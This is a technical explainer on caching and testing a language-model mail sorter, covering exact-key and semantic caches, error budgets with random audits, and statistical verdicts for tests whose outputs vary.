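Unlike a workflow log, which belongs to a single job, a cache makes each saved answer available to every later job, so two customers who send the same text get the same decision. An exact-key cache stores each answer under a key computed from everything that went into the request, and returns it only if a new request produces the same key. The key is usually a hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever the input does.

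For the mail sorter, the key has to cover:

- the full text of the message, with any earlier emails or order details sent along with it
- the prompt, including any required answer format and any tools the model may use
- the exact model version and the service that runs it
- the settings, such as temperature or the amount of reasoning

If the key omits one of these, changing it won't change the key, and the cache will return answers to the old request. Existing tools build their keys from much the same list. LangChain, a library for building AI applications, combines the prompt with a string that contains the model's name and settings. Code from the Go programming-language project caches a policy checker's verdicts under the checker's name and a hash of the policies, the text and the prompts.

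Adding too much to the key makes the cache useless. If the prompt contains the current time, no two requests will match. The cache described in lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, the documentation for a model-testing tool, includes in its key only the settings that affect the output and treats temperatures of 0 and 0.0 as the same. But it identifies each test question by number instead of text, so an edited question that keeps its number could presumably get the answer to the old version. The sorter should therefore include the text in its key.

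The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect, another tool for testing models. The institute's *Caching* recommends dated model names for cached requests. With an undated name, the cache key would stay the same when the provider changed the model. The shop would then unknowingly use the old model's decisions for old messages and the new model's for new ones.

When the shop changes the prompt or moves to a new dated version of the model, every key changes, so the old entries stop matching and the program sends each message to the model again. This is the correct behaviour, but any decision can change at once, including those that were right. Before switching, the shop can run the stored messages through the new prompt or version, compare the answers with the old entries, and have someone read the messages whose answers differ.

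The program should also leave some answers out of the cache. lmms-eval doesn't store empty answers, and the sorter should store only "yes" or "no", because the cache would return a stored error message every time. If two copies of a message arrive together, both may reach the model and get different answers, so the program has to keep the first stored answer and use it for both.

Tools for testing models have reason to cache less than a shop does, because an evaluator who repeats a question wants to see how much the answers vary. lmms-eval caches only requests without random sampling, and Inspect by default stores a separate answer for each repetition of a test. The shop caches answers to remove that variation, which helps most when the model doesn't allow a temperature of zero.

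An exact-key cache helps only with messages that recur word for word. Short requests, website forms and emails sent twice will often match, but long personal emails almost never will. Reusing an answer for a message that is only similar carries its own risks.

### How a cache changes the spread of errors

Take an extreme case in which the day's 20,000 messages consist of 200 distinct texts, each arriving 100 times. The model has a 1% chance of a random error on every call. Without a cache, the sorter makes 20,000 independent decisions. It makes 200 errors on average, with a standard deviation of

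√(20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 14

On about 19 days in 20, the total will be between 172 and 228.

With a cache that starts the day empty, the sorter makes only 200 calls and gets 2 of them wrong on average. Each wrong answer then repeats for all 100 copies of the message, so the average is still 200 errors. But the standard deviation is now

100 × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 141

The spread is ten times as large because ten is the square root of 100, the number of times each answer is used. The day's total can only be a multiple of 100:

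| Texts with a wrong stored answer | Errors that day | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 100 | 27% |
| 2 | 200 | 27% |
| 3 | 300 | 18% |
| 4 or more | 400 or more | 14% |

With the cache, a day with no errors and a day with 400 or more each happen about one time in seven, though both are practically impossible without it. If the same messages arrive the next day, the error total will be the same, because the stored answers don't change until they expire. Inspect's cache entries last a week by default, and with a similar limit the sorter would sample new answers every week.

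Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present the same arithmetic as an advantage in *Good to Go*. Their system records an agent's first run of a routine task and repeats its steps without the model. If each run with the model succeeds with probability s, the chance that K runs all succeed is s^K without a recording and s with one. If the same text arrives 100 times and s is 99%, recording raises the chance that all 100 decisions are right from 37% to 99%. The average number of errors is still one, because all 100 decisions are wrong in the other 1% of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first run is "permanently encoded".

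A cache therefore turns random errors into systematic ones. It also stores whichever answer the model gave first, even if the model would give the other answer 99 times in 100. Since each stored answer will serve 100 customers, the shop can ask three times, store the majority answer, and still make only 600 calls instead of 20,000. If errors are independent, this cuts the chance of storing a wrong answer from 1% to about 0.03%.

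The cache doesn't affect systematic errors. Suppose the model always gets 2 of the 200 texts wrong. The sorter then makes exactly 200 errors with or without the cache, and asking the model three times doesn't help. If each text instead has a 1% chance of being one the model always gets wrong, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 141 in both designs.

### Correcting a decision once

A store of decisions lets people check and correct what the model decided. A clerk who finds that the sorter misread a message can change the stored answer, and every later copy of the message gets the corrected decision. Without the store, the clerk could fix only that order, and the next copy would go back to the model. In the example, reading all 200 stored answers at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes and cover 20,000 decisions, while reading every message separately would take 167 hours. If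 some messages are more common than others, the clerk should check those first.

The corrections should go in a table of their own. If the clerk simply overwrote the cache entry, the correction would disappear when the entry expired or when someone changed the prompt. The program can look in the corrections table first:

```
if message in corrections:
    answer = corrections[message]
else:
    key = fingerprint(MODEL, SETTINGS, PROMPT, message)
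    if key not in store:
        store[key] = ask_model(PROMPT, message)
    answer = store[key]
```

The corrections depend on the message but not on the model or the prompt, because changing either doesn't change what the customer wanted. If the program also sends the model earlier emails, the table has to include them, since "Yes, please do" can be a request to cancel in one conversation and not in another. Temporal offers a similar example for content moderation, in which fixed rules override the model's verdict and the override is recorded.

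The table also gives the shop a set of messages that a model has got wrong, with the right answers, for testing any new prompt. A clerk's mistake repeats just as a model's does, so a second person should check corrections to the most common messages. Each correction applies only to one exact text, so a customer who adds an exclamation mark gets the model's own answer again.

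## Reusing a stored decision for a similar request

Unlike an exact-key cache, a semantic cache can reuse an answer when a new request is only close in meaning to an old one. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, give the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which need only one answer between them. In the mail sorter, a semantic cache would work like this:

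1. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, turns the message into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors.
2. The cache finds the stored message whose vector is nearest to the new one.
3. It computes how similar the two vectors are, usually as the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 if they point in the same direction.
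4. If the similarity reaches a threshold, say 0.9, the cache returns the stored answer, which is called a hit. Otherwise the program calls the model and stores the new message with its answer.

A lookup is much faster than a model call. In one of Schroeder and colleagues' tests, computing the vector took 0.018 seconds, while a large open model took 0.32 seconds to answer.

### Why a close match can need the opposite answer

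Suppose a customer writes, "My card was declined yesterday. Please cancel the order." The model answers "yes" and the cache stores the answer. Later, another customer writes, "My card was declined yesterday. Please don't cancel the order." The two messages differ by one word, so their vectors are probably very close. If the similarity is above the threshold, the sorter reuses the stored "yes" without calling the model and cancels an order the customer asked to keep. The model would probably have answered correctly for the second message.

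Raising the similarity threshold may not help. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore reject the harmless rewording and accept the negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the fact that embedding models learn to represent words by their contexts, and a statement and its negation appear in much the same contexts. Extra training on negated examples reduced the problem.

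Two requests can also differ only in their verb. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription". They tested a rule that allows a match only if the main verbs agree, but it didn't make the remaining matches easier to judge. The rule can't separate "Convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio", or the two messages about the declined card, because each pair shares a verb.

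### One threshold for every request

GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache from 2023, applies one fixed similarity threshold to all requests. Developers usually choose it by trial. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports trying values from 0.6 to 0.9 and settling on 0.8, where the cache answered up to 68.8% of queries and more than 97% of its hits were correct. Using a single threshold is still common. Amazon's ElastiCache service recommends one, according to *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026).

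A threshold that works on one set of requests can fail badly on another. Xin and Abouelseoud replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache that started empty. The error rates below are shares of all requests, including those sent to the model.

| Threshold | Chat prompts answered from cache | Chat prompts answered wrongly | Searches answered from cache | Searches answered wrongly |
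|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

The hit rates for chat prompts are unusually high because the data set consists of 3,500 prompts and up to 23 machine-written rewordings of each.

The error rates are also overstated, because many of the labels are wrong. The data sets group requests by meaning, and a hit counts as correct only if both requests are in the same group. When a person checked a sample without seeing the labels, many supposed errors were harmless, such as the same search with its words in a different order. Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that, at similarities of 0.97 and above, 82% of the supposed errors on chat prompts and 88% of those on searches were usable answers. That would cut the error rates in the 0.97 row to about 0.9% for chat prompts and 0.6% for searches. The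 labels were more accurate at lower similarities, so the error rates in the 0.80 row would fall less. However, only one person checked the sample, working mostly from translations.

Errors also become more frequent as the cache fills, because more requests closely match a stored one. In Schroeder and colleagues' tests, even a threshold of 0.99 gave wrong answers on 1.7% of searches after 150,000 requests, and the rate was still rising.

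No single similarity threshold can be right for every stored request. Schroeder and colleagues ran 45,000 classification prompts, including a yes-or-no question about whether a product review was friendly. The average similarity was almost the same for right and wrong matches (0.84 and 0.85), and the best threshold for an individual entry ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. The usual offline tests can hide this problem. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard measure reflects only whether better matches tend to score higher, not whether any fixed threshold is usable.

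A small model can instead check doubtful matches before the cache uses them. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, a perfect checker would have raised the hit rate by 21 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. A real checker, used without further training, added at most about 3 points on chat prompts and did worse than a plain threshold on searches. After training on labelled matches from the same data, it beat the threshold at every setting tested. A checker would be little use to the mail sorter, however, because a small model that could tell whether "yes" is the right answer to a message could do the sorting itself.

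### How vCache learns a rule for each entry

vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, replaces the common threshold with a separate rule for each stored request. The operator chooses an error budget, δ, which is the largest acceptable chance that a request gets a wrong stored answer.

Whenever the program calls the model, vCache compares the new answer with the stored answer it would otherwise have returned. It records the similarity and whether the two answers matched. From these records it fits an S-shaped curve for that entry:

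q(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t)))

Here q(s) is the chance that the stored answer is right for a new request whose similarity to the stored request is s. This chance is 50% when s = t, and γ sets how steeply it rises with s.

vCache then decides at random whether to call the model. If it calls with probability e, the request gets a wrong stored answer with probability (1 − e)(1 − q). Keeping this at or below δ requires

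e ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − q)

With an error limit of 1%, vCache can always reuse a stored answer if the probability q that it is right is 99%. If q is 98%, vCache has to call the model half the time, and if q is 90%, nine times in ten. Since a curve fitted to a few records may be wrong, vCache uses a cautious estimate of q, which leads to more calls.

The guarantee assumes that requests arrive independently from a mix that doesn't change, and that the S-shaped curve describes every entry correctly. Schroeder and colleagues checked the shape on all entries pooled and on the two entries with the most records, which had 42 and 33. Negation could break the second assumption. vCache's curve can only rise with similarity, but if a harmless rewording scores 0.96 and a negation 0.98, the stored answer becomes less likely to be right as similarity rises.

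On the chat prompts, a cache with a fixed threshold of 0.99 answered 37% of requests, with errors on 2.5% of all requests. vCache with a 2% error budget answered 41%, with errors on 0.5%. Xin and Abouelseoud later translated vCache's decision rule line by line and got a hit rate of 3.4% on chat prompts at a 5% budget, where Schroeder and colleagues had reported 54%. The difference may be partly due to what each version stores. The published algorithm adds a request only if the existing answer was wrong for it, whereas Xin and Abouelseoud's cache held many rewordings of the same request, so few entries collected enough records to be used.

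vCache doesn't make the sorter repeatable. The same message can get the stored answer on one occasion and a new one on the next, depending on the random draw. Even with a fixed threshold, the answer depends on which other customers' messages the cache has stored. A shop that wants identical messages to get identical decisions would have to check an exact-key cache first.

### How Surplus spends a shared budget

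vCache leaves much of its budget unused, as Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) report in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*. On three sets of requests in random order, its wrong answers used up only 12–55% of what the budget allowed. One reason is a lack of records. Between 33% and 64% of requests were closest to an entry with fewer than four records of its own, and vCache never reuses such an entry.

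The other reason is that vCache applies the budget to each request separately. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's daily messages have stored answers with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the other 10,000 have stored answers with a 2% chance. With a 1% budget, vCache could reuse answers for all of the safer messages but only half of the riskier ones, even if its risk estimates were exact. That makes 15,000 hits and about 110 errors, although 1% of the day's 20,000 messages would allow 200 errors. A cache with one budget for the whole day could reuse answers for all of the safer messages and 9,500 of the riskier ones, for 19,500 hits and 200 errors.

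Improving the similarity measure doesn't address either problem. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes a system that learns a better measure but keeps vCache's rule. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the system raised the hit rate on searches only from 3.0% to 3.2% at a 1% budget.

Surplus, the system that Cui and colleagues released in November 2026, pools the budget. Its condition is

(1/T) Σ hₜ(1 − cₜ) ≤ δ

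where the sum runs over all requests from t = 1 to T. T is the number of requests so far. hₜ is 1 if request t got a stored answer and 0 if it went to the model. cₜ is 1 if the stored answer was correct for that request and 0 if it was wrong. Each wrong stored answer therefore adds 1 to the sum, and everything else adds 0. (Liu, Atalar and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, set no such limit and instead weigh the cost of a mismatch against the cost of a call.)

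To estimate the risk of each reuse, Surplus pools records across rewordings of a request. When a model call shows that a stored answer was also right for a new, fairly different wording, Surplus adds the new wording to the same cluster as the old one. It can then use the whole cluster's records to estimate the risk for a rarely used entry. If the cluster also has few records, Surplus uses an average over similar clusters.

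Surplus then sorts requests into 48 bins by estimated risk and opens the bins in order, starting with the safest. A request in an open bin can get a stored answer, while one in a closed bin goes to the model. Every 100 requests, Surplus calculates how many bins can be open while keeping the predicted errors, plus a safety margin, within 75% of the budget. It opens at most three more bins at a time but can close any number at once. Each model call shows whether the stored answer would have been right, so closed bins keep providing evidence and can reopen.

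### Counting errors without seeing them

When the cache returns a stored answer, nobody finds out whether it was right. Surplus therefore audits a random 20% of the requests in open bins by sending them to the model anyway, and gives the other 80% the stored answer. For each wrong answer the audits find, Surplus estimates that it has served four others, because it serves four stored answers for every audit.

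This estimate is unbiased whatever order the requests arrive in. If the stored answer to a request in an open bin is wrong, there is a 20% chance that Surplus audits the request, which adds 4 to the estimated number of errors, and an 80% chance that a customer gets the wrong answer, which adds 1 to the true number. On average, the request adds 0.8 to both. This holds however common such requests are, whether or not they come in bursts, and whatever happened earlier, as long as the audits are chosen at random, independently of whether the stored answer is right.

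An unbiased estimate can still be some way off on a particular day. If 250 requests in open bins have wrong stored answers, customers get about 200 of them, and the standard deviation of the gap between the estimate and the true number is

√(250 × 4) ≈ 32

where 4 is the variance that each such request contributes.

Surplus keeps a running record of the audit estimate and a second estimate based on the predicted risk of the bins. It compares the larger of the two with the error budget accumulated so far, which grows with every request, and closes bins if the estimate exceeds the budget. Cui and colleagues prove that the audit estimate is unbiased, but their evidence that the cache stays within its budget comes from experiments, not a proof.

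They tested five sets of requests, each with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which makes 15 combinations. Surplus stayed within budget in every run and used at most 84% of it. vCache exceeded its budget in one combination, by 43% in its worst run. The table shows the average results at a 1% budget.

| Requests | vCache: answered from cache | vCache: budget spent | Surplus: answered from cache | Surplus: budget spent |
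|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 12% | 25.5% | 52% |
| Classification | 17.4% | 50% | 25.5% | 63% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 41% | 6.9% | 66% |
| Classification, sorted by type | 38.9% | 37% | 36.4% | 65% |
| Mixture | 7.6% | 41% | 9.5% | 64% |

### When the mix of requests changes

The prompts sorted by type were the hardest test for a threshold chosen in advance. Cui and colleagues tested a cache that called the model on the first 10% of requests, used those to set a similarity threshold that kept errors within budget, and never changed it. The cache used a statistical method called conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only if later requests resemble the early ones. Thresholds for passing doubtful decisions to a person can depend on the same condition. The cache stayed within all three budgets on the other four sets of requests. On the sorted prompts with a 1% budget,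 it ended with 11.4 to 12.5 times the permitted errors, which is more than 5,000 wrong answers to 45,000 prompts when the budget allowed 450.

The mail sorter could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop chose its threshold in a week when almost everyone was asking about delivery times. Nearly every correct answer would be "no", so almost any stored answer would be right for almost any message, and even a very loose threshold would pass. If a product recall then led many customers to cancel, the cache would still return "no" for many of their messages.

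Surplus has two protections against such changes: the ledger and the fresh records from model calls. When Cui and colleagues removed only one, the cache still stayed within budget on the sorted prompts. When they removed both, it used as much as 1.23 times the budget.

Sorting prompts by type creates an artificial change, but real customer messages change too. Xin and Abouelseoud trained their checker on public support messages to Comcast, an American telecoms company. The share of doubtful matches that could be reused rose from 1.0% in the earlier messages to 5.2% in the later ones. Training on the earlier messages made the checker worse at judging the later ones than it had been with no training. Training helped with messages to Amazon, where the share stayed steady. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change at Comcast and raised no false alarm for Amazon.

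### What the budget counts as correct

vCache counts a stored answer as correct if it matches the answer the model would have given to the new request. Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel my last email. I do want the order after all," and the model would wrongly answer "yes" to cancelling the order. A stored "yes" then counts as correct and uses none of the error budget, although it cancels an order the customer wants.

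The main experiments mostly measured whether two requests could share an answer, not whether the answer was true. For chat prompts, both Schroeder and colleagues and Cui and colleagues counted a hit as correct if the two requests were rewordings of the same original. For searches, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1-nano model had decided which queries should get the same response. For classification, both teams compared the answers as text. In Cui and colleagues' tests, these appear to be the answers from Meta's Llama 3 that came with the prompts.

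The choice of signal greatly affects how much a cache can reuse. With the labels for chat prompts, Surplus answered 25.5% of requests from the cache at a 1% budget. The figure fell to about 8.5% when a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each stored answer fitted the new request, and to 4.8% with a larger and stricter judge, Qwen3.8-27B. Surplus kept to its budget each time, but what counted against the budget differed. Cui and colleagues also had members of their group review samples of hits, and found that the labels for searches were more lenient than the reviewers. A cache that is within budget by those labels could therefore be over budget by a person's judgement.

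*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be when the model is often wrong. The researchers wrote their own version of vCache and tested it on questions that require combining several facts, for which they had the true answers. The five models they used were right only 8–38% of the time. The budget limited disagreement with the model, and 62–92% of the stored answers the cache returned were false. Using the cache lowered accuracy only slightly. One model, for example, was right on 37.9% of questions without it and 37.7% with it. When the researchers checked stored answers against the true ones instead, the cache answered only 3% of questions.

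If the budget measures disagreement with the model, the total error rate has a simple upper limit. A decision can be wrong only if the model would have got that message wrong or if the cache returned something different from the model's answer. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore at most

p + δ

where p is the model's own failure probability. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a budget of 0.5% for customer support. If the sorter's p is 1 in 1,000, it makes about 20 errors a day without a cache, and a 0.5% budget allows up to 100 more. If the shop's mail behaved like the classification prompts, Surplus would save about 3,500 model calls a day and add about 49 wrong decisions. For one-word answers, that is probably a bad trade.

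If a clerk, rather than the model, judged the audited messages, the count could include the model's mistakes on reused answers. With 3,500 hits a day and a 20% audit rate, the clerk would have about 875 messages to read, which would take more than seven hours at 30 seconds each. The shop could audit fewer messages, but the estimate would be less precise. The budget would still exclude messages that go straight to the model, because hₜ is 0 for all of them.

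## Assertions and verdicts when the output varies

A test of the sorter's judgement has to call the model live, because a replayed response repeats the old decision whatever the engineer has changed. The result can therefore vary between runs. Programmers usually write such a test as an assertion, a check that must hold for the test to pass:

```
assert ask_model(PROMPT, "Please send nothing, I've changed my mind.") == "yes"
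```

If a test expects the model to answer "yes" and the model does so 98% of the time, the test fails one run in 50 even when nothing has changed. Fifty independent tests like it all pass in only 0.98^50, or 36%, of runs. An engineer who sees the suite fail on most nights will soon stop reading the reports.

Engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. Conventional software has flaky tests too, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that puts them at 2–16% of test failures in large projects. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that AI agents pose a further difficulty because several different outputs may be equally acceptable. The sorter has only one right answer per message, but it can still give that answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

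A common remedy is to rerun a failed test until it passes. With up to three attempts, a test that passes 98% of the time on a single attempt almost never fails. But if a new prompt lowers each attempt's pass rate to 70%, the test still passes 97% of the time with reruns. Even at 50%, it passes seven times out of eight. Customers get only one attempt each, so at 70%, 30% of those who write a message like the one in the test get the wrong answer. Rerunning also discards the failed attempts that would have shown the problem. A better test keeps every result and checks the pass rate.

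### What a test can check

The form of the answer is the easiest thing to check. The sorter must return "yes" or "no", not "No, but the customer may want a refund". This check doesn't catch a "no" that should have been "yes", but it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so the program can apply it to every live decision as well as in tests.

A test can also check properties that must hold whatever the model answers. For example, the sorter should never cancel an order that has already shipped or that belongs to someone other than the sender. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a similar rule for agents, never to delete a file before backing it up. Huo and colleagues suggest borrowing property-based testing, among other methods, from conventional software. In this method, a program generates many inputs and checks the property on each. For the sorter, the inputs might include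 blank messages, very long messages and messages that mention three order numbers. The shop should also enforce such rules in ordinary code, so that a wrong "yes" can't cancel a shipped order.

Metamorphic tests compare the answers to two related inputs. Changing "Regards, Anna" to "Regards, Ahmed" should leave the answer the same, while changing "please cancel" to "please don't cancel" should reverse it. The messages don't need labels, so the shop can run these tests on as much real mail as it likes.

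The largest study of this method used 36 such relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the models broke the expected relation in 18% of about 550,000 tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, adds that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A false alarm can occur when a rewording accidentally changes the meaning, because the answer should then change too.

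Randomness causes false alarms too. If the sorter answers "yes" to both versions of a message 95% of the time, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of tests, even though the name makes no difference. The engineer should also run the unchanged message twice and see how often those two answers differ. Only a higher rate with the changed name suggests that the name matters. Metamorphic tests also miss errors that affect both versions. If the sorter misreads "Please cancel my last email" under one name, it will probably misread it the same way under another, and the two answers will match.

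Comparing the sorter's answers on a few hundred real messages with a clerk's labels catches such errors. The labels need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models' accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks.

### Correcting a model judge

Clerks are slow to check answers, so many teams use another model, called a judge, as the test oracle. The judge reads each message and the sorter's answer, and flags the answers it considers wrong. Kohl and colleagues warn that reliable judges are hard to build, partly because many return a score and someone has to choose a cut-off. A judge that answers only "right" or "wrong" also makes errors, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the actual failures.

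Suppose the judge flags 3% of the sorter's decisions. A check against a clerk's labels has shown that it catches 90% of wrong decisions and also flags 2% of right ones. If r is the true error rate, then

0.03 = 0.90 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r)

r = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 1.1%

About 114 of 10,000 decisions would be wrong. The judge would flag 102 of them, along with 198 correct decisions, so two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

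Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation. The judge's two rates have to be measured on outputs that people have labelled, and small errors in them can change the corrected error rate substantially. If the judge really flags 2.5% of correct decisions instead of 2%, the sorter's error rate is 0.6%, and if it flags 1.5%, the error rate is 1.7%. To measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the shop would need about 3,000 decisions that a clerk has labelled correct.

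The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The bottom of the fraction is the difference between the share of wrong decisions the judge flags and the share of right ones. If the two are close, the formula divides by a number near zero. An alternative, called PPI++, starts from the clerk's own count:

estimate = clerk's error rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on the whole batch − judge's flag rate on the clerk's sample)

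Suppose the clerk finds errors in 1.2% of a random sample, and the judge flags 3.4% of that sample but 3% of the whole batch. The sample probably had a slightly higher error rate than the batch. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls by half the 0.4-point difference, to 1%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero when the judge's flags have little to do with real errors.

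Neither method can correct for a judge that flags nothing in an unlabelled batch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in a live transaction-handling system. In one batch, it flagged no conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the 1978 formula gives an error rate of zero or less, however few defects the judge catches.

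If the shop changes the sorter's model, it can reuse the judge's two rates only if the judge is equally good at spotting the new sorter's mistakes. A better sorter's mistakes are presumably less obvious, so the judge may well catch a smaller share of them.

### A verdict that can be inconclusive

Once engineers have decided what counts as a pass, they can run the test many times and check the share of passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs and, for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, a threshold of 80% to allow for chance. Ten runs are too few for this, because a system whose success rate has fallen to 70% would still reach that threshold 38% of the time.

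AgentAssay, the testing framework that Bhardwaj released in March 2026, deals with luck by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive". It calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. If p̂ is the share of n runs that passed, the two ends of the interval are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. This is called the Wilson interval, and it works better on small samples than the simpler textbook formula. AgentAssay then compares the interval with the pass rate the team requires. If the whole interval is at or above the requirement, the verdict is a pass. If the whole interval is below it, the verdict is a fail. If the requirement lies inside the interval, the verdict is inconclusive.

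Bhardwaj gives the example of a system that has to pass 85% of the time and passes 90% of its test runs:

| Runs | Passes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | Just over 85% | Pass |

An ordinary assertion that the pass rate is at least 85% would have passed all three times. AgentAssay releases the new version after a pass, blocks it after a fail, and leaves the decision to a person when the result is inconclusive.

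AgentAssay runs the same input repeatedly. For the mail sorter, 200 runs on one message would measure only how well it handles that message. To estimate the failure probability p, the shop should run the sorter once on each of 200 messages drawn at random from its mail and apply the verdict to the combined results. The interval also assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs may not be, because Bhardwaj notes that some providers cache their answers to identical inputs.

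A separate verdict for each message would bring back the problem with the 50 assertions. AgentAssay blocks a release if any of its tests fails. If 50 tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm in 92% of releases. AgentAssay therefore uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 50 tests, the strongest result counts as a failure only if the chance of seeing it by luck is below 0.1%. But the correction doesn't make passing easier. If each test had a 90% chance of passing, all 50 would pass in only 0.5% of releases, and a person would have to look at nearly all the others.

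A team may also want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Bhardwaj imagines a system for routing support tickets that falls from 93% to 71% accuracy after the provider changes the model. By the paper's formula, 48 runs of each version would be enough to detect this drop nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a smaller drop takes far more runs. If the sorter's errors rose from 20 to 100 a day, its accuracy would fall only from 99.9% to 99.5%, and the shop would need about 3,200 messages for each version to detect the change.

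AgentAssay's own rule for comparing versions would do worse than this. It reports a regression only if the measured drop is statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest drop the team cares about. When the true drop is exactly δ, the measured drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule would miss about half of such regressions. This contradicts a theorem Bhardwaj presents, which says the rule will usually catch them.

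### Stopping a test early

If an engineer responds to an inconclusive verdict by adding runs until the verdict changes, a bad version gets another chance to pass by luck each time they check the results. This is a milder form of rerunning a test until it passes. The 5% limit on errors holds only if the engineer fixes the number of runs in advance.

A sequential test lets the engineer check the results after every run. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The engineer chooses a good pass rate and a bad one, and the test tracks how much more likely the results are under the bad rate than under the good one.

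Suppose the shop wants to tell apart a sorter that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of error each way. The ratio starts at 1. A right answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, because the 90% sorter is slightly less likely to give a right answer. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. The test accepts the sorter when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19.

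If every answer is right, the test accepts the sorter after 31 runs, since

0.91^n ≤ 1/19 when n ≥ ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 30.9

A sorter that is right 99% of the time gets its first 31 answers right in 73% of tests, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in 4%. If the sorter gives one wrong answer, it needs 56 right answers in total for the test to accept it. The test rejects the sorter at its second wrong answer if it has given 17 or fewer right answers by then.

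The test's error limits don't apply to sorters whose accuracy falls between the two rates. A sorter that is right 96% of the time would pass roughly half of its tests. A sorter that is right 99% of the time still makes 200 errors a day in this shop. To distinguish 99.9% from 99% with the same error limits, the test would need 326 right answers in a row.

Sequential tests save the most runs when the answer is clear. Bhardwaj considers a test that distinguishes a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with a 5% chance of failing a good version and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. A fixed-size test would need about 109 runs. Bhardwaj says the sequential test would need an average of 52 runs for the good version and 34 for the bad one, but the formulas in the paper give about 54 for both, or half as many as the fixed-size test.

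A user can apply the same idea to stop an agent partway through a task. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a test to a checking model's scores after each of the agent's steps, and raises an alarm once the scores are strong enough evidence of failure. The user sets a limit on how often the test may flag a run that would have succeeded.

### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three settings: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The 7,605 trials cost $227. The main experiment compared ways of checking for a regression:

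| Method | Live runs per check | Cost per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, pass or fail | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass or fail | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

A fingerprint summarises a run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its output was. AgentAssay compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs with a statistical test called Hotelling's T².

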